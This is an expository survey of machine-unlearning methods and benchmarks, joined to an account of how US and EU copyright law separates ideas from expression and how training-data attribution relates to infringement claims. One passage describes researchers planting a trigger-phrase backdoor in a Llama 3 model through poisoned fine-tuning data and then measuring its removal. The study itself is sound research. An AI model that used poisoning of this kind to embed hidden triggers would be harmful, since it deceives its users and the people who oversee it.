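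K-FADE therefore acts mainly on low-curvature directions, the same kind that Merullo and colleagues removed. It probably has a similar weakness, because it does little to protect abilities that are rarely needed for the retain set.

McKinney and colleagues tested K-FADE on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers on 200 invented authors. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on all the authors, forget 10 percent of them. Because the authors are invented, a model fine-tuned without that 10 percent is a clear standard for comparison. SimNPO, a recent competing method, makes the answers to be forgotten less likely without using curvature.

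| | Fine-tuned without the forgotten authors | K-FADE | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Answers about the other invented authors | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Answers about real authors | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Answers about world facts | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The last three rows show how closely the wording of the model's answers matches that of the correct answers. K-FADE preserved general knowledge well but badly damaged answers about other invented authors, even though those authors were in the retain set. On this benchmark, it separated the removed content from distant knowledge much better than from closely related content. This may be because the invented authors resemble one another and few examples support each of them.

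A high forget quality score doesn't prove that the two models behave alike. The score is the p-value of a test that compares how strongly the models prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, so a high value means only that the test found no clear difference. In a version of the experiment with 5 percent of the authors, K-FADE scored 0.87. But when asked which genre one forgotten author wrote in, the K-FADE model produced a broken string of names, while the model fine-tuned without her gave a fluent wrong answer, "horror".

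A second benchmark, WMDP, measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. K-FADE lowered another 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64 to 30 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58 to 57 percent. But the model regained most of its lost accuracy on the biology questions after 200 more training steps on non-hazardous biology papers. The papers are unlikely to have retaught all those answers, so much of the knowledge probably remained in the model, unused.

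### Protecting what the forget set shares with other data

Some examples in a forget set have more in common with the retained data than others. *GUARD*, a method by Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), gives those examples less weight. For each forget example i, it computes the dot product between the example's gradient and the average gradient of the retain set:

aᵢ = (average retain gradient) · (gradient of example i)

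It then converts these scores into weights whose average is 1:

wᵢ = n × exp(−aᵢ/τ) / [sum of exp(−aⱼ/τ) over all n forget examples]

The constant τ controls how much the weights differ, and Niu and colleagues set it to 0.03. If three forget examples score 0, 0.03 and 0.06, their weights are about 2.0, 0.73 and 0.27. The example that shares most with the retained data therefore gets about a seventh of the weight of the one that shares least.

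When used to forget the same 10 percent of TOFU's authors, gradient ascent alone reduced the match between the model's answers and the correct ones for retained authors from 99 to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. GUARD raised this to 22, which is still very poor. It worked better with NPO, an objective that pushes less hard as the forgotten answers become less likely. Adding GUARD to NPO raised the match for retained authors from 79 to 89 and barely changed the match for forgotten authors, which went from 35 to 34.

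These figures aren't comparable with those for K-FADE. On the same scale, SimNPO scored 80 on the retained authors in Niu and colleagues' experiments but only 44 in McKinney and colleagues' experiments. The training set-up evidently matters as much as the choice of method.

*RapidUn*, by Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), weights the retain set as well as the forget set. It estimates the influence of every example on every other example in both sets, then averages the results into two scores:

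forget example's score = α × (influence on forget set) − β × (influence on retain set)

retain example's score = γ × (influence on retain set) − δ × (influence on forget set)

The constants α, β, γ and δ are zero or positive, and higher scores give larger weights. The method raises the loss most on forget examples that represent the unwanted behaviour and are largely unrelated to anything else. It also trains most on retain examples that support other abilities without reinforcing that behaviour.

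Zhao and colleagues planted an unwanted behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by adding trigger phrases to about 10 percent of the fine-tuning instructions and replacing the answers with science-fiction text. They then tried to remove the behaviour using about 40 of the 799 planted examples and three times as many clean ones.

| | Unwanted answers, known triggers | Unwanted answers, new triggers |
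|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 84% | 46% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 13% |
| Influence within each set only | 16% | 11% |
| All four kinds of influence | 15% | 10% |
| Retrained on clean data | 5% | 4% |

Influence weighting clearly helped, but most of the gain came from influence within the forget set and within the retain set. The terms that measure overlap between the two sets added only about one percentage point. A separate test gives those terms more support. When the retain examples closely resembled the forget examples, perplexity on clean text rose less with RapidUn (from 44.4 to 45.1) than with a baseline method (from 45.2 to 48.5).

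A planted trigger is an easy target because the unwanted answers are unrelated to the instructions. Zhao and colleagues say their experiments don't establish that copyrighted content was deleted. GUARD and RapidUn protect shared abilities partly by forgetting less where the data to forget overlaps with the data to keep. This helps when the overlap is grammar or general knowledge, but is a problem when it includes the content someone wants to remove.

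### What a retrained model would still know

In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (September 2026), Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues tested a method that alters training images in directions derived from the influence formula and then updates the model on the altered images, instead of using influence to change the weights directly. They hoped this update would have the same effect as removing the forget set.

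Wu and colleagues tested three possible uses and set a pass criterion for each in advance. They tried to make small image classifiers forget 5,000 random CIFAR-10 photographs, then compared the results with models retrained without those photographs. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

| Possible use of the altered images | Compared with | Seeds passed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the forget set directly | The same update with unaltered images | 0 of 3 |
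| Protecting accuracy while another method forgets | Ordinary training on retained images | 1 of 3 |
| Giving another method a faster start | Two simpler starting points | 0 of 3 |

With the first seed, even the best model updated on altered images still correctly classified every photograph it was meant to forget, while the retrained model got 94.6 percent right. The third use also failed on speed, because computing the directions made it 30 to 36 percent slower than the faster of the two simpler starting points.

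The forgotten photographs were a random sample, so a model that never trained on them should classify them about as well as any other new photographs. The target for any unlearning method was therefore the retrained model's accuracy of about 95 percent, not zero. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forgotten photographs to 20 percent, but only by ruining the classifier, whose accuracy on everything else also fell to about 20 percent.

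Wu and colleagues also found two errors in the existing public code. The code calculated the changes on cropped and flipped images but applied them to the original ones. Its changes to the labels were too small for the computer's number format, so the labels never changed, and any effect attributed to changing them must have come from the fine-tuning around them. The results above come from image changes with the first error corrected.

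The negative results apply to random deletion in image classifiers and to one way of using influence, so they don't show that K-FADE's weight update fails or that changing text can't alter a language model. Luo and colleagues did change behaviour by rewriting responses, but they wrote the new responses to produce a chosen effect instead of deriving the changes from the influence formula.

### A novel that other pages describe

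Predicting what a retrained model would output is especially difficult for a well-known novel. Suppose the training data contains 50 copies of a detective novel and 400 reviews, summaries and fan pages that name the murderer. The trained model can recite the first chapter and names the murderer correctly 95 percent of the time.

If the forget set contains only the 50 copies, a model retrained without them should no longer recite the chapter. But it might still name the murderer 90 percent of the time, because the reviews and summaries identify the murderer. An edit that makes the model forget the murderer would then remove too much, since the model could have learned this without the novel.

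Adding the 400 other pages to the forget set changes the target to a retrained model that has learned neither the text nor the plot. That model would also lack whatever else it would have learned from those pages, such as a critic's views on detective fiction. The right forget set depends on what the person asking for removal is entitled to remove, which no unlearning method can determine.

The retain set matters just as much. If it includes the reviews, the directions that support the plot should have higher curvature than those that support the novel's exact wording, so K-FADE should remove mainly the wording. That is the right result when the forget set contains only the copies. If the retain set is a sample of general encyclopedia articles, the calculation does not protect the plot.

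In the forgetting step, GUARD would give the least weight to the passages that have the most in common with the reviews. These may be the most famous scenes, and if the reviews quote them, the model might keep the wording that the novelist most wants removed.

A forget set can also be incomplete. The novel's text may appear in the training data as excerpts, translations or copies with a few words changed. If the developer misses enough of these, the model may still be able to recite the novel because of them. An edit based on the known copies may suppress passages as they appear in the forget set and leave others intact, as BalancedSubnet did with the quotations.

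The MUSE benchmark includes a test of removing particular content while keeping related knowledge. Its forget set is the Harry Potter books, and its retain set comes from a fan wiki about them. It tests separately whether the model can recite the books and whether it can answer questions about them. If a fact appears in both the books and the wiki, the model is supposed to both forget it and keep it, so the questions need to avoid such facts or count them as known from the wiki.

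Results on MUSE's other collection, of news articles, show that a model can lose nearly all its ability to recite a text but keep much of its knowledge of the content. Niu and colleagues report that NPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's recitation score from 58.4 to 1.5, but lowered its score on questions about the same articles only from 63.9 to 44.8. Adding GUARD barely changed the score on those questions, to 45.2, and raised the score on questions about retained articles from 37.2 to 50.0. We would need the score of a model retrained without the articles to know whether 45 is too high.

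A third MUSE test checks whether an outsider could detect that the articles had been in the training data. A score between −5 and 5 percent counts as success. The original model scored −99.8, NPO scored 93.0, and NPO with GUARD scored 98.2. The change from negative to positive suggests that unlearning went too far and made the articles abnormally unlikely. An outsider could therefore detect the attempt to remove a text even after the model stops reciting it.

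### Removing the text, the knowledge or the style

A request to remove a novel can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

| What to remove | How to test the edited model | What a fair comparison model would lack | What should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Ask it to continue passages from many starting points, and count exact and near matches | Copies and long excerpts of the novel | Plot facts available elsewhere, and other books |
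| The knowledge | Ask about the plot in new wording, in several languages and in both directions | The novel and any pages about it in the forget set | Facts about other novels, and the ability to discuss plots |
| The ability to write in the style | Ask for new scenes with new characters, and have readers judge whether they resemble the author's work | The author's books and any imitations in the forget set | Dialogue, description and other authors' styles |

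Tests for the novel's text should include passages outside the forget set and prompts that begin mid-sentence. The developer should also train the edited model briefly on unrelated or loosely related text and repeat the tests. If the model then reproduces the novel again, the edit only suppressed it.

Testing for knowledge takes more care because models can use some facts in only one direction. A model that can't answer "Who killed the gardener?" might still complete "The butler's victim was" or pick the right name from a list. A low score alone doesn't show that the removal succeeded, since the model may have lost the ability to answer questions about novels in general.

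Removing every passage a model can recite might still leave it able to write new scenes in an author's style. This ability is a skill, because the model can apply the style to characters and events that appear nowhere in the training data.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, provide some evidence that knowledge and manner of expression need different edits. They tried to remove dangerous knowledge and toxic language from four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their objective for removing knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent. A different objective, which acted on toxicity-related directions in nine layers, reduced it by 6 to 24 percent. These directions varied considerably from layer to layer, so editing a single layer would probably miss much of the behaviour.

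A novelist's style is much subtler than toxicity, and no simple classifier can determine whether a scene sounds like a particular author. A model can also usually learn the style from many sources, including imitators, parodies and other writers in the same genre. If a model trained without the author's books can still write convincingly in that style, removing the books' contribution won't remove the ability. If it can't, the style is more like the cipher, a general skill learned from few sources. An edit could then remove the style only by taking away the model's ability to write new scenes in it.

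## How copyright law separates ideas from expression

A novelist who wants a developer to remove a book from a model may be thinking of its wording, its plot or its style. Judges have been deciding for well over a century which of these an author can stop other writers from borrowing. Copyright gives authors rights over protected expression, which is the original wording, images or detailed arrangement of a work. It leaves ideas, facts and methods free for anyone to use.

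In the United States, copyright covers original works fixed in a lasting form, such as a book, a recording or a film. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act (*17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright*, 1990) excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" from protection, however the author describes or illustrates it. The copyright in a geometry textbook therefore covers its explanation of how to find the slope of a line, but not the method.

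Facts aren't on the statute's list of exclusions, but courts exclude them too. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, uses the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example of such facts.

### Two comedies about a mixed marriage

An imitator can take more than a work's basic idea without copying its full text, for example by taking the plot or the characters. The classic ruling on such copying is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation* (1930). The playwright Anne Nichols claimed that Universal had taken its film *The Cohens and The Kellys* from her play *Abie's Irish Rose*.

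In the play, a widowed Jewish merchant in New York insists that his son marry an Orthodox Jewish woman. The son has already secretly married an Irish Catholic, whom he introduces to his father as Jewish. Her father, just as fierce about his religion, arrives too late to stop a rabbi from marrying them again. Both fathers disown the couple. About a year later, each father turns up at Christmas with presents for a grandchild, and they make peace when they discover there are twins.

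The film is about two poor families, one Jewish and one Irish, who live side by side and hate each other, though religion plays no part in the story. The Jewish daughter secretly marries the Irish son. Her father inherits a fortune, moves into a grand house and chases the young man away. When he learns that the money belongs to the Irish father, he goes to give it up, and the two men agree to share it.

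Hand held that copyright can't stop at the exact words, because a plagiarist could then escape by making trivial changes. But he also observed that many descriptions fit any play, and that they become more general as they leave out more of what happens. Somewhere in this series of abstractions, the description becomes an idea, and the playwright's rights end. For *Abie's Irish Rose*, the series might look like this:

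| Description of the play | Does it also fit the film? |
|---|---|
| The full script | No |
| A son passes off his Catholic wife as Jewish, two devout fathers disown the couple, and a Christmas visit to the twins reconciles them | No |
| A Jewish father and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, a grandchild is born, and the fathers are reconciled | Yes |
| Two young people marry although their families are enemies | Yes, and it also fits *Romeo and Juliet* |

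The most detailed description that fits both works covers the quarrel, the marriage, the birth and the reconciliation. Hand ruled that this was too general for anyone to own. He was willing to assume that Nichols had invented the theme and that Universal had used it because of her success, but neither would have given her ownership of it.

Hand treated the characters in the same way. If *Twelfth Night* were under copyright, closely imitating Sir Toby Belch might infringe it, but merely including a riotous knight who disturbs the household would not. The less an author develops a character, the less there is to protect. Hand wrote that Nichols's young lovers were "loving and fertile" and that nothing more could be said about them.

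Nichols's side prepared a chart of the emotions that characters in both works displayed, including love, anger and anxiety. Hand found it useless because the labels were so broad. The chart listed "love" for both fathers, although Nichols's merchant adores his son and the father in the film shows affection for his daughter only once.

Nichols is now a standard introduction to copyright infringement, but Litman (2015), in *Silent Similarity*, argues that modern readers have forgotten the problem behind it and similar early cases. Judges had to determine how a work made entirely of pictures could infringe one made entirely of words. Since they couldn't compare sentences, they had to compare descriptions of the two works.

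### Sorting a computer program into levels

Ideas are harder to separate from expression in computer programs, because much of what a programmer writes exists to make something work. In *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992), Judge Walker turned Hand's series of abstractions into a procedure for such cases, now called the abstraction-filtration-comparison test.

Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframe computers. A component called ADAPTER let the program run on different operating systems by translating its requests. In 1984, programmer Claude Arney left the company for its competitor Altai and took ADAPTER's source code with him, in breach of his employment agreement. He used it to write a similar component, OSCAR, copying about 30 percent of OSCAR's code from ADAPTER. The trial court accepted that nobody else at Altai knew about the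 copying.

After Computer Associates sued in 1988, Altai locked Arney's copy away. Eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR spent about six months rewriting the copied parts. Altai accepted liability for the original version, and the trial court awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for it. The appeal concerned the rewritten version, OSCAR 3.5. It shared almost no lines of code with ADAPTER, but Computer Associates argued that it still had ADAPTER's structure.

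Under Walker's test, the court first works backwards from the plaintiff's code to the program's overall purpose and describes its structure at each level. This is the abstraction step. In the filtration step, the court removes whatever copyright doesn't protect at each level. Besides ideas, this includes three kinds of material:

- **Elements dictated by efficiency.** If there is essentially only one way to express an idea, the expression merges with the idea and anyone may copy it. This rule, called merger, grew out of *Baker v. Selden* (1879), which concerned a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included ruled forms. The Supreme Court held that others could use the system, and also the forms, because the system required them. A programmer may have many possible ways to write a routine but only one or two efficient ones.
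- **Elements dictated by external factors.** Fiction has stock elements that a subject practically demands, known as scènes à faire. In a case about works on the Hindenburg disaster, these included German beer halls and songs. For software, the equivalents include the computer's specifications, compatibility with other programs and common industry practice.
- **Material in the public domain.** An author can't gain rights over material that is free to everyone by including it in a new work.

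In the comparison step, the court asks whether the defendant copied any of the remaining expression and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's program. The trial judge, George Pratt, had already compared the programs level by level:

| Level | What Pratt found | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Almost no identical lines in OSCAR 3.5 | No similarity to compare |
| Parameter lists (the information that routines exchange) and macros (single commands that start a series of operations) | A few resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, while the rest were in the public domain or necessary for the program to function | Too little to infringe |
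| Services requested from the operating system | The overlap followed from the systems the programs had to work with | Filtered out |
| General outline | Similar, but simple and obvious to anyone who knew what the programs did | Filtered out |

The appeals court agreed that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe. Walker made one correction to Pratt's method, which had filtered the defendant's program instead of the plaintiff's. Altai's own additions were irrelevant to what it might have taken. Starting from the defendant's program could also cause a court to miss a small copied part that was vital to the original.

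In *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) describe the test as the main tool for software cases in US courts. The Tenth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, uses it for every kind of work. Other courts have applied similar filtering to buildings, dolls and child safety locks.

### Thin and thick protection

The less protected expression a work has left after filtering, the closer a copy must be to infringe. As Haviv and colleagues explain, a work with little protected expression has thin protection, which covers only exact or nearly exact copying. Examples include a news article that mainly reports facts and an ordinary product photograph. A competitor can photograph the same bottle from a similar angle but can't reproduce the original picture.

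A novel with well-developed characters and an intricate plot has broad copyright protection. Someone who rewrites every sentence may still infringe by keeping the distinctive characters, their relationships and the way the story unfolds.

Hard work doesn't broaden copyright protection. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court rejected the theory that copyright rewards the effort of collecting facts. Judge Walker relied on that ruling to reject Computer Associates' argument that companies would stop investing in program design without broad protection.

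Protection can also change over time. Haviv and colleagues note that courts filter out a work's unprotected elements as of the date of the alleged infringement, so an element that was once original may by then have become an industry standard or a genre convention. But a fictional character can gain protection as its author develops it. They cite *Google v. Oracle* (2021) to show that widely used software interfaces may have lost protection. The Supreme Court decided that case on fair use, an exception that permits some copying of protected material, so it only weakly supports the claim.

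### Copying in fact and substantial similarity

An infringement claim requires both copying in fact, meaning the defendant derived the work from the plaintiff's, and substantial similarity between the two works' protected expression. Hand found no such similarity, so he didn't have to decide whether Universal had used Nichols's play. Nichols would have lost even if Universal had admitted borrowing her theme.

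Plaintiffs seldom have direct evidence of copying, such as Arney's stolen source code. They usually show that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a chance to see or hear it, and that the works are alike in ways that suggest copying. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), Judge Jerome Frank wrote that the similarities could be striking enough to prove copying with little or no other evidence of access.

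A defendant can answer that they created their work independently, which isn't infringement even if the two works are identical. Walker gave the possibility of independent creation as a further reason to disregard efficient program structures, since competent programmers may well arrive at the same design separately.

Unprotected material can still be evidence of copying in fact. If a new telephone directory repeats a misprinted number from an older one, its publisher probably copied the older directory, although nobody owns the number. To decide whether copying occurred, a court can compare both works in full and hear from experts. Under *Arnstein*, however, whether the defendant took too much depends on how ordinary members of the work's audience respond, and expert testimony is irrelevant to that question. Walker relaxed this restriction for software because most people can't read code.

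Scheffler and colleagues report two legal scholars' criticisms of the *Arnstein* approach. Pamela Samuelson finds it hard to apply because key terms have different meanings in its two parts. Mark Lemley thinks it uses experts at the wrong stage, since ordinary people can often notice copying but may need help deciding whether it was improper. Lemley's objection is persuasive where much of a work is unprotected. For example, a listener who notices that two songs sound alike may not know that the resemblance comes from a chord sequence common to the genre.

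### Choosing the level of abstraction

The standard criticism of all these tests is that no rule fixes the level at which expression becomes an idea. Hand accepted this in *Nichols*, writing that "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." Thirty years later, he concluded that such decisions would inevitably be ad hoc.

The level of abstraction a court chooses can decide a case. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), another appeals court treated a program's overall purpose as its only idea, and any structure not necessary for that purpose as expression. The purpose in that case was to manage a dental laboratory efficiently. Walker rejected this rule because a program consists of many smaller routines, each with its own idea. Under the *Whelan* rule, Computer Associates would have had a much stronger claim to ADAPTER's structure.

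Filtering makes the decision less arbitrary, because the parties can bring evidence about whether a design was efficient or standard in the industry. But the court still must choose the levels of abstraction and decide where the ideas begin. Suppose two detective novels contain the same twelve incidents in the same order, with different characters and settings. A court could accurately describe what they share as a murder in an isolated house, which is an idea, or as the full sequence of incidents, which might amount to a protected plot.

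Scheffler and colleagues quote one critic who thinks the tests only explain a finding of similarity that judges have already reached in some other way. Their paper proposes a mathematical measure for the comparison step but leaves the filtering to the courts.

Balganesh (2024), in *Learned Hand's Copyright Law*, views this uncertainty more favorably. He calls Hand's method "empowered incertitude" and argues that it helps explain why Hand's rulings have lasted. Hand wrote that the line would seem arbitrary wherever a court drew it, but that this was no excuse for not drawing it. He had no doubt which side Nichols's case fell on. The lack of a rule matters most when two works share a detailed plot but little wording, and much less when they share only a theme or whole pages of text.

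### Tables and shelves in the European Union

EU law also protects expression but not ideas, though its test for infringement differs. In December 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on two furniture disputes. A Swedish manufacturer claimed that the retailer Mio's dining tables infringed the copyright in the manufacturer's own tables. The Swiss manufacturer USM made a similar claim against the German online shop konektra over a modular furniture system.

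The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025) summarizes the ruling that an object qualifies for copyright if it reflects its author's personality through free and creative choices. Choices dictated by technical constraints don't count, much as American law filters out functional elements. To decide whether a later object infringes, a national court must determine whether it recognisably reproduces creative elements of the original.

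The overall visual impression of the two objects is irrelevant to that decision. In the United States, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit's test includes the impression a work makes on a reasonable observer. The EU court also held that a work's degree of originality is irrelevant, so a work with few creative elements doesn't receive the weaker, thin protection it would in the United States. Such a work still has fewer protected elements to copy, but if a competitor copies one recognisably and changes the rest, the owner could have a claim in the EU that thin protection would not support.

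Independent creation is a defence in both systems. The EU court added that courts cannot refuse protection merely because someone else might create a similar object. A national court must determine whether independent creation happened.

The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, proposes a sequence close to Walker's filtration in its opinion on the case, *The Protection of Works of Applied Art under EU Copyright Law*. To identify the protected elements, the society first sets aside basic building blocks, such as shapes and colours, and ideas that merge with their expression. It then excludes choices for which the designer had few alternatives, and finally choices that were obvious or trivial.

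The word "recognisable" has drawn criticism. Rosati (2025) points out in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment* that the court didn't specify who has to recognise the copied elements, and an interior designer might notice elements that an ordinary customer would miss. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art?* also objects that the requirement comes from a case about sound recordings, which the law protects whether or not they are original.

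According to Mondaq's *The Fender Stratocaster before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf*, the Düsseldorf court was apparently the first in Germany to apply the ruling to an infringement case. On 22 December 2025, it ordered a Chinese company to stop distributing replicas of the guitar's body. The decision did little to clarify what "recognisable" means, because the replicas were nearly identical to the original and the court gave a default judgment.

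### What a departing employee may take

Trade secret law separates skill from stored content more directly, because it has to deal with what people remember when they leave a job. Employees who change jobs may use the general knowledge, skill and experience they gained at work, but not their former employer's secrets. Saunders and Golden (2018), in *Skill or Secret?*, connect this rule to the need to protect competition and employees' freedom to move. Courts in all fifty US states follow it, according to *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (2019), but employees build their general skill partly by working with their employer's secrets. Murphy (2023), in *Can't Get It out of My Head*, explains that it is especially unclear how the law applies to information an employee merely remembers. Arney's case involved both stolen code and knowledge from his old job. He persuaded Altai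 to give its program a separate component for communicating with the operating system, an idea he got from working on ADAPTER. Copyright couldn't protect that idea, but trade secret law can protect ideas and methods. The appeals court sent the trade secret claim back for a new decision, because OSCAR 3.5 might still contain Computer Associates' secrets even though it contained none of the company's protected expression.

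## Comparing attribution with the copyright test

Splitting an influence score into shared and specific parts resembles the abstraction-filtration-comparison test, since both procedures set aside what is common and examine the remainder. But they set aside different things, so a developer cannot run an attribution method on an output to predict even roughly what a court would decide about it. The scores can still help with one part of an infringement claim.

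In a hypothetical case, a novelist has written a mystery in which a retired botanist on a small island catches a murderer because an orchid flowers in the wrong month. A model trained on the book writes a story with the same botanist, island and orchid under different names, and the novelist sues.

| Part of the claim | What the court does | Nearest equivalent in attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in fact | Decides whether the story derives from the novel | The novel's influence on the story |
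| Abstraction | Describes the novel at several levels, from its wording to its theme | Global, group and specific influence |
| Filtration | Sets aside ideas, facts and stock elements | Subtracting the influence the novel has on many outputs |
| Comparison | Judges how much of the remaining expression the story took and how important it was | None |

### Levels of description and levels of influence

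A level of abstraction is a description of the novel, such as "a murder on an island" or "a botanist notices an orchid flowering in the wrong month." Anyone can check whether such a description fits the model's story. A level of influence is an average over a set of outputs. It can show that the novel helps the model write many stories, but not which feature of the novel helps. When Han and colleagues removed the music segments that mattered most to a cluster of outputs, the model did worse on that cluster, but nobody could say what its outputs had in common, and a court couldn't do much with a level that nobody can describe.

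Filtration has the same problem. The court removes some elements of the novel, such as the island setting, and keeps the others. Subtracting shared influence only lowers the novel's score, without showing which elements produced the rest. If the specific part of the score is 0.3, it might come from the orchid or from a fact about ferry timetables in the author's note. Scoring the book passage by passage would narrow this down, but a single passage can mix facts with protected phrases.

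### Rare facts and famous characters

Even a perfect split wouldn't follow the legal boundary. Influence measures how much an output depends on a text, while the law asks whether the thing taken is something an author can own. All four combinations occur:

| | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned from few sources** | The year the Beinecke Library opened | A paragraph from a little-read novel |
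| **Learned from many sources** | How to find the slope of a line | The Batmobile |

If a model learned the year the Beinecke opened from only one page, its answer depends on that page about as specifically as an answer can. The page's author still has no copyright claim over the answer, because copyright doesn't protect facts such as dates.

The Batmobile is the opposite case. Haviv and colleagues cite *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), in which the character was Batman's car, to show that a sufficiently developed character keeps its protection across stories and formats. Thousands of web pages describe the car, and in a sample of superhero stories those pages' influence would mostly look shared. Subtracting the shared part would discard what the owner can protect.

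An element may be common because many writers used it independently when the subject called for it, like the beer halls in works about the Hindenburg, or because many people copied or discussed one author's invention. Courts filter out elements of the first kind but usually not the second. Neither frequency counts nor influence scores record who took what from whom, so neither can be used alone to distinguish the two kinds.

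Haviv and colleagues similarly conclude that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. A model may reproduce material that copyright doesn't protect, or infringe a novel's copyright without reproducing any passage verbatim.

### What the scores can add to proof of copying

Attribution is relevant to copying in fact, which is a question of whether the output depended on the novel. If the novel is in the training data, the novelist has shown access but still has to show that the resemblance came from her book. If removing the novel from the training data made the orchid clue far less likely, and removing other detective fiction did not, that would count against independent creation. If models trained without the novel still produce the clue, the resemblance probably has another origin, which could help the developer.

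A low attribution score for the novel itself is weak evidence against copying, because the model may have learned the clue from other copies or from a fan page that retells the plot. Indirect copying is still copying, so a useful experiment has to remove from the training data every copy of the book and everything derived from it.

A model can reproduce a work without having learned it mainly from the file its output is compared with. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) describe how Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion weights, generated nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. They compared its output with the British text in Books3, a collection of pirated books. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, because the model wrote in American English. It may have converted the spelling, but more likely it had learned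 the wording largely from American copies. This hardly matters for an infringement claim, since both editions are the same novel, but an attribution method that identified the British file as the source could be wrong.

The scores often rank single passages in the wrong order, so they also need checking before anyone relies on them in court. At best, they can help a court decide whether the story derives from the novel. They can't settle whether the orchid clue is an idea or protected expression, or whether the story took too much of it.

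### Measuring similarity and genericness

Scheffler and colleagues have tried to formalize parts of the test that attribution leaves out. They measure substantial similarity by description length, the number of bits needed to specify a work. They compare how much new information someone would need to produce the alleged copy if they had the original work with how much they would need if they had only its unprotected elements.

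In the orchid dispute, a writer who has only the novel's unprotected ideas might need 40,000 bits to specify the model's story, and one who also has the novel might need 15,000. The 25,000-bit saving suggests that the story took a good deal of expression from the novel. Renaming every character hardly changes the result, because an instruction to replace one name with another takes few bits. The measure by Morris and colleagues similarly counts how many bits a trained model saves over a reference model.

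To use the measure, someone must first decide which elements are unprotected. Finding the shortest description of a novel is also impractical, so the two sides would have to propose descriptions and argue about them. A saving in bits shows that two works are similar, but not why. If two writers independently wrote the same long passage, the saving would still be large. Whether the similarity came from copying is a separate part of the claim, which attribution addresses.

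For filtration, Uri Hacohen and co-workers proposed in 2024 using generative models to estimate how generic an element is. A model has learned from a vast number of works, so it can help rank expressive elements by how common they are, and a court could treat the most common as candidates for filtering. This should work well for stock elements such as beer halls. It should work badly for the Batmobile, which is common because many works reuse the same original, unless the count covers only independent uses. The model's training cutoff also matters, because it may fall years before or after the alleged infringement.

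CopyJudge, a system from 2025, automates the whole abstraction-filtration-comparison test for images. Several vision-language models break the generated picture and the original into elements, set aside the unprotected ones and debate how similar the rest are. The system then gives a score with reasons. This is closer to a court's analysis than an influence score is, because it compares the content of the pictures. But the models may agree only because they learned the same errors about copyright. The comparison also can't show whether the generated picture derives from the original.

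### Comparing with a model that never had access

A further proposal tries to prevent copying in advance by limiting how much a model can depend on any one work. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak introduced it in 2023 under the name near access-freeness. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, sets out the definition and its weaknesses. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work c, every prompt x and every output y that the model can produce,

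log₂ [p(y | x) / safe_c(y | x)] ≤ k

Here safe_c is a "safe" model trained without access to c. The left side is the increase in the output's log-probability compared with that model, so it is close to a leave-one-out influence measured in bits. The definition caps it for all outputs at once. It follows that

p(something substantially similar to c | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_c(something substantially similar to c | x)

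If k is 10 and the safe model would reproduce the novel's first page once in a trillion attempts, the deployed model does so at most about once in a billion.

Vyas and his co-workers also showed how to build such a model from any training method. The developer splits the data into two parts so that each work appears in only one of them, and trains a model on each part. For every possible text, the combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these lower values so that they add up to 1 across all texts. Suppose the first model was trained on the novel and produces its opening with probability 0.9, while the second does so with probability one in a million. If the lower values for all texts add up to 0.1, rescaling multiplies each by ten, so the combined model produces the opening once in 100,000 attempts, and k is log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

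Cohen proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still copy its training data word for word. This can happen when one model recites a passage with certainty and the other spreads its probability thinly over every possible text. The passage is then the only text to which both models give any probability, so rescaling raises its probability to 1. The definition still holds, but only with a k so large that the limit is meaningless. In Cohen's construction, a prompt containing only the work's unprotected ideas triggers the copying.

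The definition also covers only one prompt at a time, so a user who sends a fixed series of prompts can recover k bits of the training data with each one. At k = 10, a hundred prompts could yield 1,000 bits, perhaps enough for a short paragraph.

Cohen's alternative is named after the clean room, in which people without access to a protected work write a replacement, much as Altai did with OSCAR. It compares a user's chance of copying with the real model to the same user's chance with a hypothetical model trained on the same data, minus the protected work and everything that stems from it. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if any user whose chance of copying with the hypothetical model is at most β has a chance of at most κ with the real one. The definition covers everything the user does with the model, including a long series of prompts.

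A user who pastes in a chapter and asks the model to repeat it would also copy it in the clean room, so the guarantee doesn't cover her. It does cover someone who only asks for the novel by name, because a model that had never trained on the book or anything derived from it would be almost unable to recite the text.

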